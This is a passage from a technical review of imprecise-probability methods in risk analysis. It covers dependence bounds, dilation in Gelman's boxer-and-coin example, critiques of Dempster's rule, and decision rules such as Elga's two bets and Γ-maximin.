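Dependence does not affect some calculations. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so a decision that depends only on an expected total requires no assumption about dependence. Dependence is also usually irrelevant to a sum or product if one of the two quantities is known only as an interval. But it does affect the variance of a sum. For two quantities with variances of 1 and 5, Gray and colleagues find that the variance of the sum can be anything from 1.5 to 10.5, while independence gives 6.

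When failure probabilities are uncertain, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues distinguish dependence between the failures from dependence between the uncertainties about their probabilities. Suppose one production batch in ten is defective, and safeguards from a defective batch fail with probability 0.1 while all others never fail. A safeguard from an unknown batch then fails with probability 0.01. Two safeguards from the same unknown batch both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, although their failures are independent once the batch is known. A Bayesian gets this result by using the same unknown failure probability for both safeguards. Multiplying the two averages wrongly treats the failures as independent when the batch is unknown, and gives 0.0001, a tenth of the correct figure.

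Miralles-Dolz and colleagues also recalculated the pressure tank example with p-boxes for the relays. The probability that the tank meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ was between 0.969 and 1 if the failures were independent, between 0.88 and 1 with a mixture of assumptions about dependence, and between 0 and 1 with no assumptions about it. The last result is vacuous, but it shows that the apparent confidence of at least 96.9% depends on the analyst's assumption of independence.

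In *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*, Nikolov and Hristov tested the effect of dropping the independence assumption from a method for estimating the probability of rare failures. The method multiplies the probabilities of a series of less extreme events. Each probability is estimated from simulations that start from the previous ones, so the estimates are related. Nikolov and Hristov ran the analysis 100 times, at one level of numerical accuracy, on a standard test function with a failure probability of about 0.0066. Fewer than 10% of the 95% intervals contained that value when the analysis assumed independence, compared with 51% when it used dependency bounds. This is a large improvement but still far short of 95%, and Nikolov and Hristov suspect that much of the remaining error comes from the underlying simulation method.

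### Poor arithmetic or a missing assumption

The same interval can be wide for different reasons. Suppose a valve is stuck with probability 0.01 and not stuck with probability 0.99. Software that applies the Fréchet bounds to "stuck and not stuck" returns 0 to 0.01, the same interval as for the two safeguards. But the valve cannot be both, so the correct probability is 0. This is the repeated-variable problem again, and simplifying the expression removes the excess width.

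No simplification can narrow the interval for the safeguards. An analyst can check this by looking for a situation that fits everything known and produces the extreme value. One such situation is a flood that disables both safeguards and is the only thing that ever disables either. No such situation exists for the valve, so the Bayesian complaint that bounds are wider than the evidence warrants is correct there. The complaint is correct for the safeguards only if the analyst has evidence about dependence and has not used it.

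A fault tree can combine both problems. Suppose each safeguard fails if a shared power supply fails, with probability 0.001, or if it has a fault of its own, with probability 0.009. An analyst who enters the safeguards as separate events, each with probability 0.01, gets a range of 0 to 0.01 for the probability that both fail. Entering the power supply once, as an event that disables both, raises the lower bound to 0.001. The upper bound remains 0.01 because the safeguards' own faults might still coincide. If the engineers can show that those faults are independent of each other and of the supply, the probability that both safeguards fail is about 0.0011.

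## The coin and the fight: what happens when evidence is combined

Evidence can create dependence. Two components may fail independently, but once a warning light shows that they are in the same state, anything an engineer knows about one also bears on the other. Bayes' rule accounts for this when the probabilities are exact, but an analyst working with bounds has to choose a rule for incorporating the evidence. In an example by the statistician Andrew Gelman, two common rules seem to go wrong in opposite directions.

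### A fair coin and an unknown fight

Gelman (2006), in *The Boxer, the Wrestler, and the Coin Flip*, imagines a fight between the world's greatest boxer and the world's greatest wrestler. Nobody knows the probability p that the boxer wins. Someone also tosses a fair coin, independently of the fight. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let Y be 1 if the boxer wins and 0 if the wrestler wins. A witness to both events reports only that X = Y, so either the coin came up heads and the boxer won, or it came up tails and the wrestler won.

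Because the coin and the fight are independent, these two cases have probabilities p/2 and (1 − p)/2. Hence

P(heads | X = Y) = (p/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)/2) = p

A Bayesian with a uniform prior for p averages over its values and gets a probability of 0.5 for heads, the same as before the report. If the prior has a mean of 0.7 instead, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and would have fallen to 0.3 if the witness had reported that X and Y differed. The two reports are equally probable, so the results average 0.5.

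An analyst who allows every value of p and updates each distribution separately gets bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of heads, which was exactly 1/2 before the report. If the witness had reported that X and Y differed, the probability of heads would be 1 − p, and the bounds would again be 0 and 1. This loss of a known probability, whatever the witness reports, is called dilation. Gelman objected that the method leads to the claim that "we can say nothing at all about the coin flip". In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note that dilation also conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

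The result is less strange when each value of p is considered separately. If the boxer was almost certain to win, the report is strong evidence of heads, and if the wrestler was, it is strong evidence of tails. The analyst does not know which case holds, and so cannot tell which side of the coin the report favors. Keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 would mean assuming that p is 1/2, but the analyst declined to assume anything about p.

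Readers later discussed the example on Gelman's website, in *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again*. Mike Grosskopf wrote to Gelman that the example confuses who won the fight with p, the boxer's chance of winning beforehand. With a uniform prior on p, learning that X = Y ties the winner to the coin but does not change the distribution of p, because X = Y had probability 1/2 for every p, whereas learning that the boxer won would raise the mean of p. Gelman replied only that he was too tired to think about it and that the example went back to discussions with Augustine Kong around 1988. Another reader wanted to recover a probability for heads by averaging over p. That works, but it requires a prior for p, so it is the Bayesian solution and does not fix the bounds.

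### When dilation can occur

Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman proved in 1993 that bounds on an event can dilate only if the credal set contains a distribution under which the event and the evidence are independent. If the upper bound rises, the evidence makes the event more probable under some distribution in the set. If the lower bound falls, the evidence makes it less probable under another. Assuming the set contains all mixtures of its members, gradually shifting the mixture from the first distribution to the second changes the association from positive to negative, so it must be zero for some mixture. For the coin, this happens at p = 1/2, where the report gives no information about heads.

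The condition is useful in practice because engineers can often rule it out. Suppose component A fails with a well-established probability of 0.01, and a new component B fails independently with an unknown probability p. A light shows whether the two are in the same state. If it shows "same",

P(A has failed | same) = 0.01p / (0.01p + 0.99(1 − p))

This equals 0.01 only if p is 1/2 (or, trivially, if the light could tell nothing). The bounds for two ranges of p are as follows:

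| Range for p | A has failed, given "same" | A has failed, given "different" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.00001 to 0.0011 | 0.083 to 0.91 |

With the narrower range, "same" makes a failure of A less probable than 0.01 and "different" makes it more probable, so the bounds do not dilate. The bounds after "different" are wide, but they still give the engineer reason to inspect A. Few engineers would consider a failure probability of 1/2 for a safety component. Gelman's example loses all information because it admits every value of p. If p for the fight were known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the bounds for heads would still dilate, but only to 0.4 and 0.6. A defender of bounds can accept both results.

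### Dempster's rule turns ignorance into one half

Belief functions have their own rule for combining evidence. Dempster's rule takes two mass functions from independent sources, intersects every set of one with every set of the other, and multiplies their masses. Some pairs of sets have no value in common. The rule discards the mass of those pairs, K, and rescales the rest so that it sums to one:

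m(C) = [ Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) ] / (1 − K), over all A and B whose intersection is C

Suppose two inspectors each assign a mass of 0.5 to "the plant complies" and leave the other 0.5 on "complies or does not comply". The combined mass on compliance is 0.75, because only the product of the two uncommitted masses, 0.25, stays uncommitted. That is reasonable if the inspectors worked separately. If both relied on the same test results, belief in compliance should have stayed at 0.5. A Bayesian who multiplied two likelihoods from the same data would make the same mistake.

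In Gelman's example, the coin puts a mass of 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and total ignorance about the fight puts all its mass on "boxer or wrestler". The combination has a mass of 1/2 on heads with either winner and 1/2 on tails with either winner. Intersecting these two sets with X = Y leaves "heads and boxer" with a mass of 1/2 and "tails and wrestler" with a mass of 1/2. Both belief and plausibility that the boxer won are now exactly 1/2:

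| Method | Heads, before | Heads, given X = Y | Boxer, before | Boxer, given X = Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prior with mean 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Every value of p | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

A report that X and Y differ would also give the boxer a probability of 1/2. Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng, who compare several updating rules in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, call this contraction, the opposite of dilation. They ask why the analyst did not rule out certain values beforehand if every possible report rules them out.

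Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *Comment*, a reply to Gong and Meng, explain that Dempster's rule keeps only the distributions in a credal set under which the observed event was most probable, and applies Bayes' rule to those. The masses for the coin and the fight allow the two to be dependent, so X = Y could have had a probability as high as one, if the boxer wins exactly when the coin comes up heads. Using the rule when the witness reports X = Y in effect assumes this dependence. Using it when the witness reports that they differ in effect assumes the opposite, that heads means a win for the wrestler. Both assumptions contradict Gelman's description of the example, in which the coin and the fight are independent. If the analyst included only distributions with that independence, X = Y would have probability 1/2 for every p, so the rule would discard none of them and the bounds for the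 boxer would remain 0 and 1.

Augustin and Schollmeyer suggest a compromise that keeps every distribution under which the observed event had at least a fraction α of its largest possible probability. The bounds for the boxer become 0.375 and 0.625 with α = 0.8, but remain 0 and 1 if α is 0.5 or less. Someone still has to choose α, and Augustin and Schollmeyer acknowledge that the compromise is not coherent in Walley's sense.

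### What the witness meant

Gong and Meng point out that the report can mean two things. The witness may have watched both events and noticed that the results happened to match, or may somehow know that the coin decides the fight. On the second reading, the boxer's chance is 1/2, and Dempster's rule gives the right answer. On the first, which most people would assume, they find bounds of 0 and 1 sensible because the relationship between the two events is unknown. They connect this with Shafer's 1985 point that interpreting an update properly requires a protocol that specifies what a person could have learned, as well as what the person did learn.

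Shafer (1992) also gives a more basic defence of the rule, comparing evidence with standard examples, mainly the partly reliable witness mentioned earlier and a message in a randomly chosen code. Suppose a sender chooses the code by tossing the coin to decide whether "same" stands for the boxer or the wrestler. A recipient who knows nothing about the fight then has evidence of strength 1/2 for each fighter winning, and Dempster's figure describes that evidence well enough.

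The recipient keeps the coin's original probabilities after reading the message. By the formula above, the probability of heads is then p, so the original value of 1/2 is the correct probability only if p is 1/2. A value of 0.5 may be defensible as a measure of how much the evidence supports the boxer, but it is wrong as a lower bound on the probability that the boxer won whenever p is below 0.5.

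In *Settle the unsettling*, Chuanhai Liu and Ryan Martin test the answers by how often they would mislead someone. They require that, in at most a fraction α of all cases, an event happens while its stated upper probability is α or less. Dempster's rule fails this test for the fight because it always gives the boxer an upper probability of 1/2, even if the boxer is certain to win and so wins every time. Only bounds of 0 and 1 pass for the fight. For the coin, a probability of 1/2 passes because heads comes up half the time over all reports, and this answer is far more informative than the dilated bounds.

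This lets an analyst avoid dilation by ignoring the report when predicting the coin. But the guarantee applies to both reports taken together. If p is 0.9, heads comes up in 90% of the cases in which X = Y and in 10% of the others. Someone who bets at even odds only after hearing that X = Y could lose steadily without knowing why. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Rejoinder*, add that a requirement is questionable if sometimes only vacuous bounds can satisfy it.

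### Three prisoners and a sure loss

A stronger case against Dempster's rule comes from the problem of the three prisoners, which is a version of the Monty Hall problem. An official has chosen one of the prisoners A, B and C at random for a pardon, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one with the pardon, the guard could have named either B or C, and nobody knows how the guard chooses. Let δ be the probability that the guard then names B. Bayes' rule gives

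P(A lives | guard names B) = (δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ / (1 + δ)

which lies between 0 and 1/2. Gong and Meng compare three rules. The generalised Bayes rule, their name for updating every distribution in the set, gives these bounds. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, as if δ were one. The geometric rule, which counts only the evidence that definitely supports the reported event, gives exactly 0, as if δ were zero. By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the guard names C.

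The probability that A lives was exactly 1/3 before the guard answered, and Dempster's rule makes it exactly 1/2 whichever name the guard gives, which allows a sure loss. A follower of the rule would sell a ticket that pays $1 if A lives for $0.34 before the answer and buy it back for $0.49 afterwards, losing 15 cents either way. For 1/2 to be correct after either name, the guard would have to name B every time A has the pardon and also name C every time. The masses describe the problem correctly, but no distribution in the credal set gives both answers, so the fault is in the rule, at least for anyone who intends to bet or decide on the numbers.

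The generalised Bayes rule dilates A's 1/3 chance of living to a range from 0 to 1/2, but Gong and Meng prove that it cannot cause a sure loss. Its bounds can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose A may swap fates with C after the guard has named B. C's chance of living is between 1/2 and 1, and A's is at most 1/2, so swapping cannot reduce A's chance.

### The same poll under three rules

Gong and Meng also give an example with missing data, which resembles the gaps in many safety records. In a hypothetical poll before the 2016 US election, 40% of respondents state both their party and their candidate, 20% state only their party, 20% only their candidate, and 20% neither. The answers are evenly divided between Democrats and Republicans and between Clinton and Trump, so Clinton's share among all respondents lies between 30% and 70%. The three rules give different ranges for Clinton's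 share among Democrats:

| Rule | Respondents who count | Clinton's share |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | Every way of filling in the missing answers | 17% to 83% |
| Dempster's | Everyone who could be a Democrat | 29% to 71% |
| Geometric | Only those known to be Democrats | 33% to 67% |

The ranges among Republicans are the same. Learning a respondent's party therefore widens the range under two of the rules and narrows it under the geometric rule. Gong and Meng prove that whenever evidence dilates the bounds under either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule, it must contract them under the other.

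We can check which range is right in this example. The missing answers could make 60% of respondents Democrats, with 10% of all respondents being Democrats who vote for Clinton and 50% being Democrats who vote for Trump. Clinton's share among Democrats would then be about 17%. The data allow this, but both narrower ranges exclude it. The widest range is therefore the best possible one, and a Bayesian who finds it too wide has to add an assumption about the people who did not answer.

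Dempster noted in 1967 that his rule gives narrower intervals than updating every distribution. Shafer did not regard this as a defect, because he rejected the interpretation of beliefs and plausibilities as bounds on a probability. In a passage from 1990 that Augustin and Schollmeyer quote, he wrote that "a probability-bound interpretation is incompatible with Dempster's rule". This position protects the theory but creates a problem in risk assessment. A regulator who compares a belief and a plausibility with a tolerance limit normally takes them as bounds on a probability. If an analyst obtained them with Dempster's rule, they may not be bounds, and a plant could appear to comply even though it would exceed the limit under some distributions that fit the evidence.

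Gong and Meng describe their comparison as part of a "broken dream". One of them had hoped for decades that Dempster's rule was the natural extension of Bayes' rule to bounds. In a comment on the paper, the philosopher Gregory Wheeler preferred the generalised Bayes rule because it is coherent. Gong and Meng reply that an analyst who starts in total ignorance can never learn anything by using it, the same defect that made the set of all priors useless for the component with 1,000 trials. Dempster's rule allows learning from that starting point, but may lead to a sure loss. For an analyst who wants bounds on an accident probability, avoiding the sure loss matters more, because a little prior knowledge can remove the ignorance and nothing comparable removes the loss.

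### Two doctors who disagree

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. Two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule multiplies and rescales:

| Diagnosis | One doctor | The other doctor | Product | Combined mass |
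|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The rule makes a brain tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very improbable. But a Bayesian with the same numbers gets the same answer. Suppose the three diagnoses have equal prior probabilities, and the numbers in the doctors' columns are the likelihoods of their findings. Multiplying each row and rescaling, as Bayes' rule requires, again gives the tumour a probability of one. Any other prior that does not exclude a tumour gives the same result.

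The tumour comes out as certain because one doctor gave concussion a zero and the other gave meningitis a zero, so if both are right, only the tumour remains. Suppose each doctor instead gives 0.98 to the preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others. The combined figure for the tumour is then 0.0001 / 0.0197, or about 0.5%. Even if each doctor moves only 0.0001 from the preferred diagnosis to the one previously excluded, the tumour falls from certainty to 34%.

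An analyst can also use belief functions to express doubt about the doctors. If each is unreliable with probability 0.1, the analyst multiplies each doctor's masses by 0.9 and puts the remaining 0.1 on "any of the three". Dempster's rule now gives meningitis and concussion each a belief of about 0.47, while the tumour has a belief of 0.01 and a plausibility of 0.06. This is a sensible summary of two experts who contradict each other, and the method follows Shafer's example of the partly reliable witness.

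Zadeh's example therefore does not favour Bayesian methods over belief functions, but it does show that an analyst should report how much mass the rule discarded. In the original version, K is 0.9999, so the analyst should ask whether both doctors examined the same patient. Philippe Smets, who developed a variant of the theory, used the rule without rescaling, which keeps the conflict visible in the result. He blamed most of the errors in the literature on uncritical use of Dempster's rules. In Bayes' rule, the overall probability of the data, p(data), provides an equivalent warning, but it is just as easy to overlook once the result sums to one.

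### Knowledge in the form of conditional probabilities

Some of the difficulty arises before any evidence is combined. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on probabilistic reasoning and causation, argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that belief functions have trouble representing incomplete knowledge, especially when it is expressed in conditional sentences. We can test this with the seal from the section on expert judgement, which fails with probability 0.2 in cold weather and 0.01 in warm weather. Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two kinds of weather and that the engineers have no idea which to expect.

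As before, the bounds on its failure probability are 0.01 and 0.2. A credal set with one distribution for each probability c of cold weather expresses exactly what the engineers know. No belief function has the same lower probabilities. Each single combination of weather and outcome, such as "cold and fails", has a lower probability of 0, because c could be 0 or 1. The following pairs of combinations have positive ones:

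| Event | Lower probability |
|---|---|
| The seal fails | 0.01 |
| The seal works | 0.80 |
| Cold and fails, or warm and works | 0.20 |
| Cold and works, or warm and fails | 0.01 |

The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets inside it. The single combinations have no mass, so each pair would need a mass equal to its own lower probability. These masses add up to 1.02, but the total must be one.

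A common alternative is to encode each conditional statement as a separate mass function and combine the two with Dempster's rule. The combined belief that the seal fails is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, which is the mass assigned to the seal failing in both kinds of weather. The plausibility is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.208. These bounds are too wide at both ends, because the probability of failure is between 0.01 and 0.2 whatever the weather. Pearl identified such failures in reasoning by cases and in chains of if-then rules.

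In this example, belief functions give wider bounds than the evidence warrants, as Bayesians object, and an extreme input is not the cause. The objection does not apply to credal sets, which give the right range without a prior for the weather. Shafer replied to Pearl that belief functions suit evidence that resembles the standard examples, such as reports from witnesses of doubtful reliability. That is a fair defence, but it narrows the theory's use. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to belief functions*, lists reliability and risk analysis among the theory's applications, but the branches of an event tree are mostly conditional probabilities. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, maintained that belief functions needed extensive study before anyone could apply them safely. An analyst can avoid this problem by keeping the conditional probabilities in a credal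 set and using masses only for evidence that arrives as masses. With a tolerance limit of 0.2, the seal then passes, whereas the encoded belief function leaves the result undecided.

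## Two bets that should not both be refused: deciding with bounds

If the limit were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the seal would be acceptable under some distributions in the credal set and unacceptable under others, and the engineer would still need a rule for deciding. The Bayesian rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Bayesians' first objection to the bounding methods is that bounds have no satisfactory counterpart to this rule. The philosopher Adam Elga gave the best-known version of this objection.

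### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a person who can take either, both or neither of two bets on a proposition H, such as rain tomorrow:

| | H is true | H is false | Expected value if P(H) = p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | 15 − 25p |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The person decides on A and then immediately on B. They know about both offers in advance, learn nothing about H in between and care only about money. Taking both bets gains them 5 for certain, while refusing both gains nothing. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person will accept at least one.

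Anyone with a single probability p will accept at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, B is worth taking if p is above 0.4, and every p meets at least one of these conditions. If someone can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.8, the expected value of A is between −5 and 12.5, and that of B is between −7.5 and 10. Refusing a bet is worth 0, which lies inside both ranges, so a rule that makes such bets optional permits the person to refuse A and then B.

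A stricter rule could prevent this, such as betting as if p were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. Elga objects that a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45. People adopted bounds because they thought some evidence was too vague to justify an exact probability, so it would be odd for the same evidence to justify an exact price. In Elga's example of vague evidence, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

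### Six rules and what they choose

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules on one example. A coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and a person has to choose one of six options:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
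| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

The worst-case rule, known in the literature as Γ-maximin, chooses the option with the highest lowest expected value. A weighted mix, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives the lowest expected value a weight α and the highest a weight 1 − α. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Maximality keeps every option unless some single alternative is better under all the distributions. Interval dominance discards an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of another. Finally, an analyst can convert the bounds into a single probability and proceed as a Bayesian would. The results for the coin, and for Elga's bets when the person considers each one separately, are as follows:

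| Rule | Coin | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 5 | refuse | refuse |
| Weighted mix, α = 0.5 | 3 | accept | accept |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2 or 3 | optional | optional |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3 or 5 | optional | optional |
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5 or 6 | optional | optional |
| Single probability at the midpoint | 3 | accept | accept |

The worst-case rule, the weighted mix and the single probability give each option a single number, so they rank all the options. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance may leave several options unranked. As Troffaes notes, these three rules have the advantage that better knowledge of the probabilities can only shorten the list of remaining options. The worst-case rule, by contrast, usually picks one option even when nothing is known about the probabilities.

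Options 5 and 6 show why the lists differ. Option 6 is worse than option 1 unless the probability of heads exceeds 0.75, which is outside the range. Maximality therefore rejects option 6, but interval dominance keeps it because the two options' ranges of expected values overlap. This is the repeated-variable problem again, since comparing the ranges lets the coin have different probabilities of heads for the two options.

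Option 5 is never the best choice, because option 2 is better if the probability of heads is below 0.35 and option 3 is better if it is above. Maximality keeps option 5 because neither of the other two is better than it at every probability in the range. But someone who chooses option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the certain 2.35 from option 5. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which never keeps an option that such a lottery beats. Interval dominance is still useful as a first screening because it needs only two expected values for each option, or 12 for the six options, compared with 30 for maximality.

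Under the weighted mix, the decision depends on α, the weight given to the worst case. In Elga's example, a person accepts bet A if α is below 0.71 and bet B if α is below 0.57. If α is 0.8, the person refuses both, as they would under the worst-case rule.

### Converting bounds to a single probability

The midpoint rule can lead to a sure loss, which is a more serious fault than its false precision. Suppose exactly one of three pumps is faulty and nobody knows which. The probability that any given pump is faulty has bounds of 0 and 1, so the rule puts a value of $0.50 on a ticket that pays $1 if that pump is faulty. A person who bought all three tickets for $0.49 each would pay $1.47 and get back $1. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that someone who follows the midpoint rule may bet in a way that no one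 with a single probability would.

Smets proposed a conversion for belief functions that avoids this sure loss. It divides the mass on each set equally among the set's members, so each pump gets a probability of 1/3. However, the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, gives an example with three economic scenarios about which an investor knows nothing:

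| Investment | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49 | 70 | 2 | 40.3 |
| Y | 22 | 76 | 25 | 41.0 |

With equal probabilities, Y is slightly better. If the investor splits scenario 1 into "scenario 1 with life on Mars" and "scenario 1 without life on Mars" and treats the four cases as equally probable, the averages are 42.5 for X and 36.25 for Y, so the investor should switch to X. The same difficulty arose with the pipe, where the answer depended on whether the engineer used the diameter or the cross-section.

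### Treating the two bets as one decision

If the person chooses once among taking A, B, both or neither, none of the six rules allows taking neither, because taking both is worth 5 under every distribution and taking neither is worth 0. E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance allow any of the other three choices, and the worst-case rule requires taking both. The person can refuse both bets, as in Elga's problem, only when deciding on them one at a time.

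Someone who follows the worst-case rule can avoid the problem by looking ahead. After accepting A, the person would accept B too, because holding both bets guarantees 5, while A alone has a worst case of −5. After refusing A, the person would also refuse B, whose worst case is −7.5. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the person accepts A. Elga originally counted this rule among those that permit refusing both bets, but conceded in the errata that it escapes the argument. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* defends bounds by pointing to a rule of this kind.

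Looking ahead is less effective with maximality or E-admissibility, because B is still optional after the person refuses A and nothing prevents a second refusal. One remedy is to choose a plan for both bets and stick to it, so that a person who refuses A because they plan to take B must then take B. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. On one day she refuses A and is then offered B, and on another she is offered only B. Her beliefs about H and the consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same on both days, yet she must accept B on the first day to stick to her plan and may refuse it on the second. Elga sees no reason for the difference, since breaking a plan costs Sally no money.

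Another proposal is that after someone refuses A, they should narrow their bounds on H to between 0.6 and 0.8, the range in which refusing A was right. This makes bet B look good, but it treats a choice as evidence. By the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make someone more confident of rain, even though they have learned nothing about the weather.

Sticking to a plan seems less strange than this, but it means that a rational choice no longer depends only on what can still happen. Many people would accept that, because Sally had a reason to take B when she made the plan, namely that refusing both bets was worse than taking both. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele instead argue that refusing both bets can be reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they point out that Elga's argument would also show that any two goods are comparable, since people who cannot rank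 two goods face similar sequences of choices. That conclusion seems too strong. But someone who refuses both bets still loses the 5, and avoiding that loss requires a plan or a rule that ranks all the options.

### Avoiding a sure loss

Defenders of bounds can also cite Walley's proof that a person who buys several bets, each for no more than its lowest expected value over the credal set, cannot suffer a sure loss, meaning a loss in every outcome. Under any distribution in the set, each bet's expected value is at least its price, so the expected total gain is not negative, as it would be if every outcome lost money.

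The guarantee requires only that the credal set contain at least one distribution. Someone who would pay $0.51 each for tickets on a proposition and its negation fails this test, because no distribution gives both a probability of at least 0.51. Walley's condition of coherence is stricter. Suppose a person would pay up to $0.30 for a ticket on a leak in the first valve and up to $0.40 for one on a leak in the second, and knows that at most one valve leaks. These prices imply that a ticket on a leak in either valve is worth at least $0.70. If the person would pay at most $0.50 for that ticket, the prices are incoherent, though they allow no sure loss. Applying the theory raises the $0.50 to $0.70.

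This answers the Dutch book argument, but not Elga's example. Someone who refuses A and B loses nothing but passes up a certain gain. The lowest expected values of the two bets are −5 and −7.5, while the pair is worth exactly 5. Coherent bounds value the pair correctly if it is offered as a pair, but they do not require anyone to accept two bets that look doubtful separately. Elga's example relies on an advantage of using a single probability, which is that the values of the bets always add up to the value of the pair.

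### Axioms for the worst-case rule and the weighted mix

Bayesians also rely on axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few conditions must maximise expected utility, and Savage extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. Savage's axioms include the sure-thing principle, under which a result that two options share in some circumstance should not affect the choice between them.

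Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people violate this principle. In a well-known version, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Consider four bets, each of which pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has one of the stated colours:

| Winning colours | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
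| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People commonly prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. No single probability distribution is consistent with both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than black, and adding yellow to both sides cannot reverse that. The worst-case rule leads to the same choices, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and 2/3 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow.

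Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the worst-case rule in 1989. They kept the requirement that a person can compare any two options, but weakened von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. They required this only when the third option is a sure amount. They also assumed that spreading a stake over two equally good options never makes a person worse off. A person who meets these conditions (and some technical ones) behaves as if choosing the option with the highest worst-case expectation over a set of priors.

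Jean-Yves Jaffray provided a foundation for the weighted mix by applying the independence condition to mass functions instead of probability distributions. The value of an option is then an average over the sets of possible consequences, weighted by their masses, and the value of each set depends only on its best and worst members. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz had already shown that plausible conditions lead to a similar result under complete ignorance. Denœux reports that Thomas Strat interpreted α as the decision maker's own probability that the ambiguity will turn out badly, which would mean that the weighted mix contains a subjective probability.

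These theorems refute the claim that only Bayesian choices have an axiomatic basis, but they do not show that their axioms are better than Savage's. A Bayesian can still regard Ellsberg's results as evidence of a common mistake. Maximality, by contrast, has preferences that respect the sure-thing principle, because it compares two options by the difference between their payoffs, which is zero wherever the payoffs are equal. But it cannot rank red against black, nor the other two bets against each other, so it permits the common choices in Ellsberg's example without providing any reason for them.

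### Paying not to learn

A further cost appears when the person can learn something before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian never expects to lose from free evidence. If e stands for the possible findings and a for the available actions,

Σ P(e) max E[gain from a | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) E[gain from a | e]

where each maximum is over the actions a. The left side is the expected gain if the person learns e and then chooses, and the right side is the expected gain from choosing without it. The average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages.

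Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, one of black marbles and one of white. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble comes from, and a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without further information, the expected gain from betting is 1. A person who first learns which urn it is will bet only if it is the black one, which raises the expected gain to 1.5.

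With bounds, by contrast, a person may pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads costs 0.45. Its expected gain is 0.05, so someone who follows the worst-case rule buys it. Now suppose Gelman's witness first offers to say whether the coin matched the fight between the boxer and the wrestler. After either report, the probability of heads dilates from 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1. Buying could then lose 0.45 in the worst case, so the person would refuse the ticket. Hearing the report reduces the expected gain from 0.05 to 0, so the person would pay the witness up to 0.05 to keep quiet.

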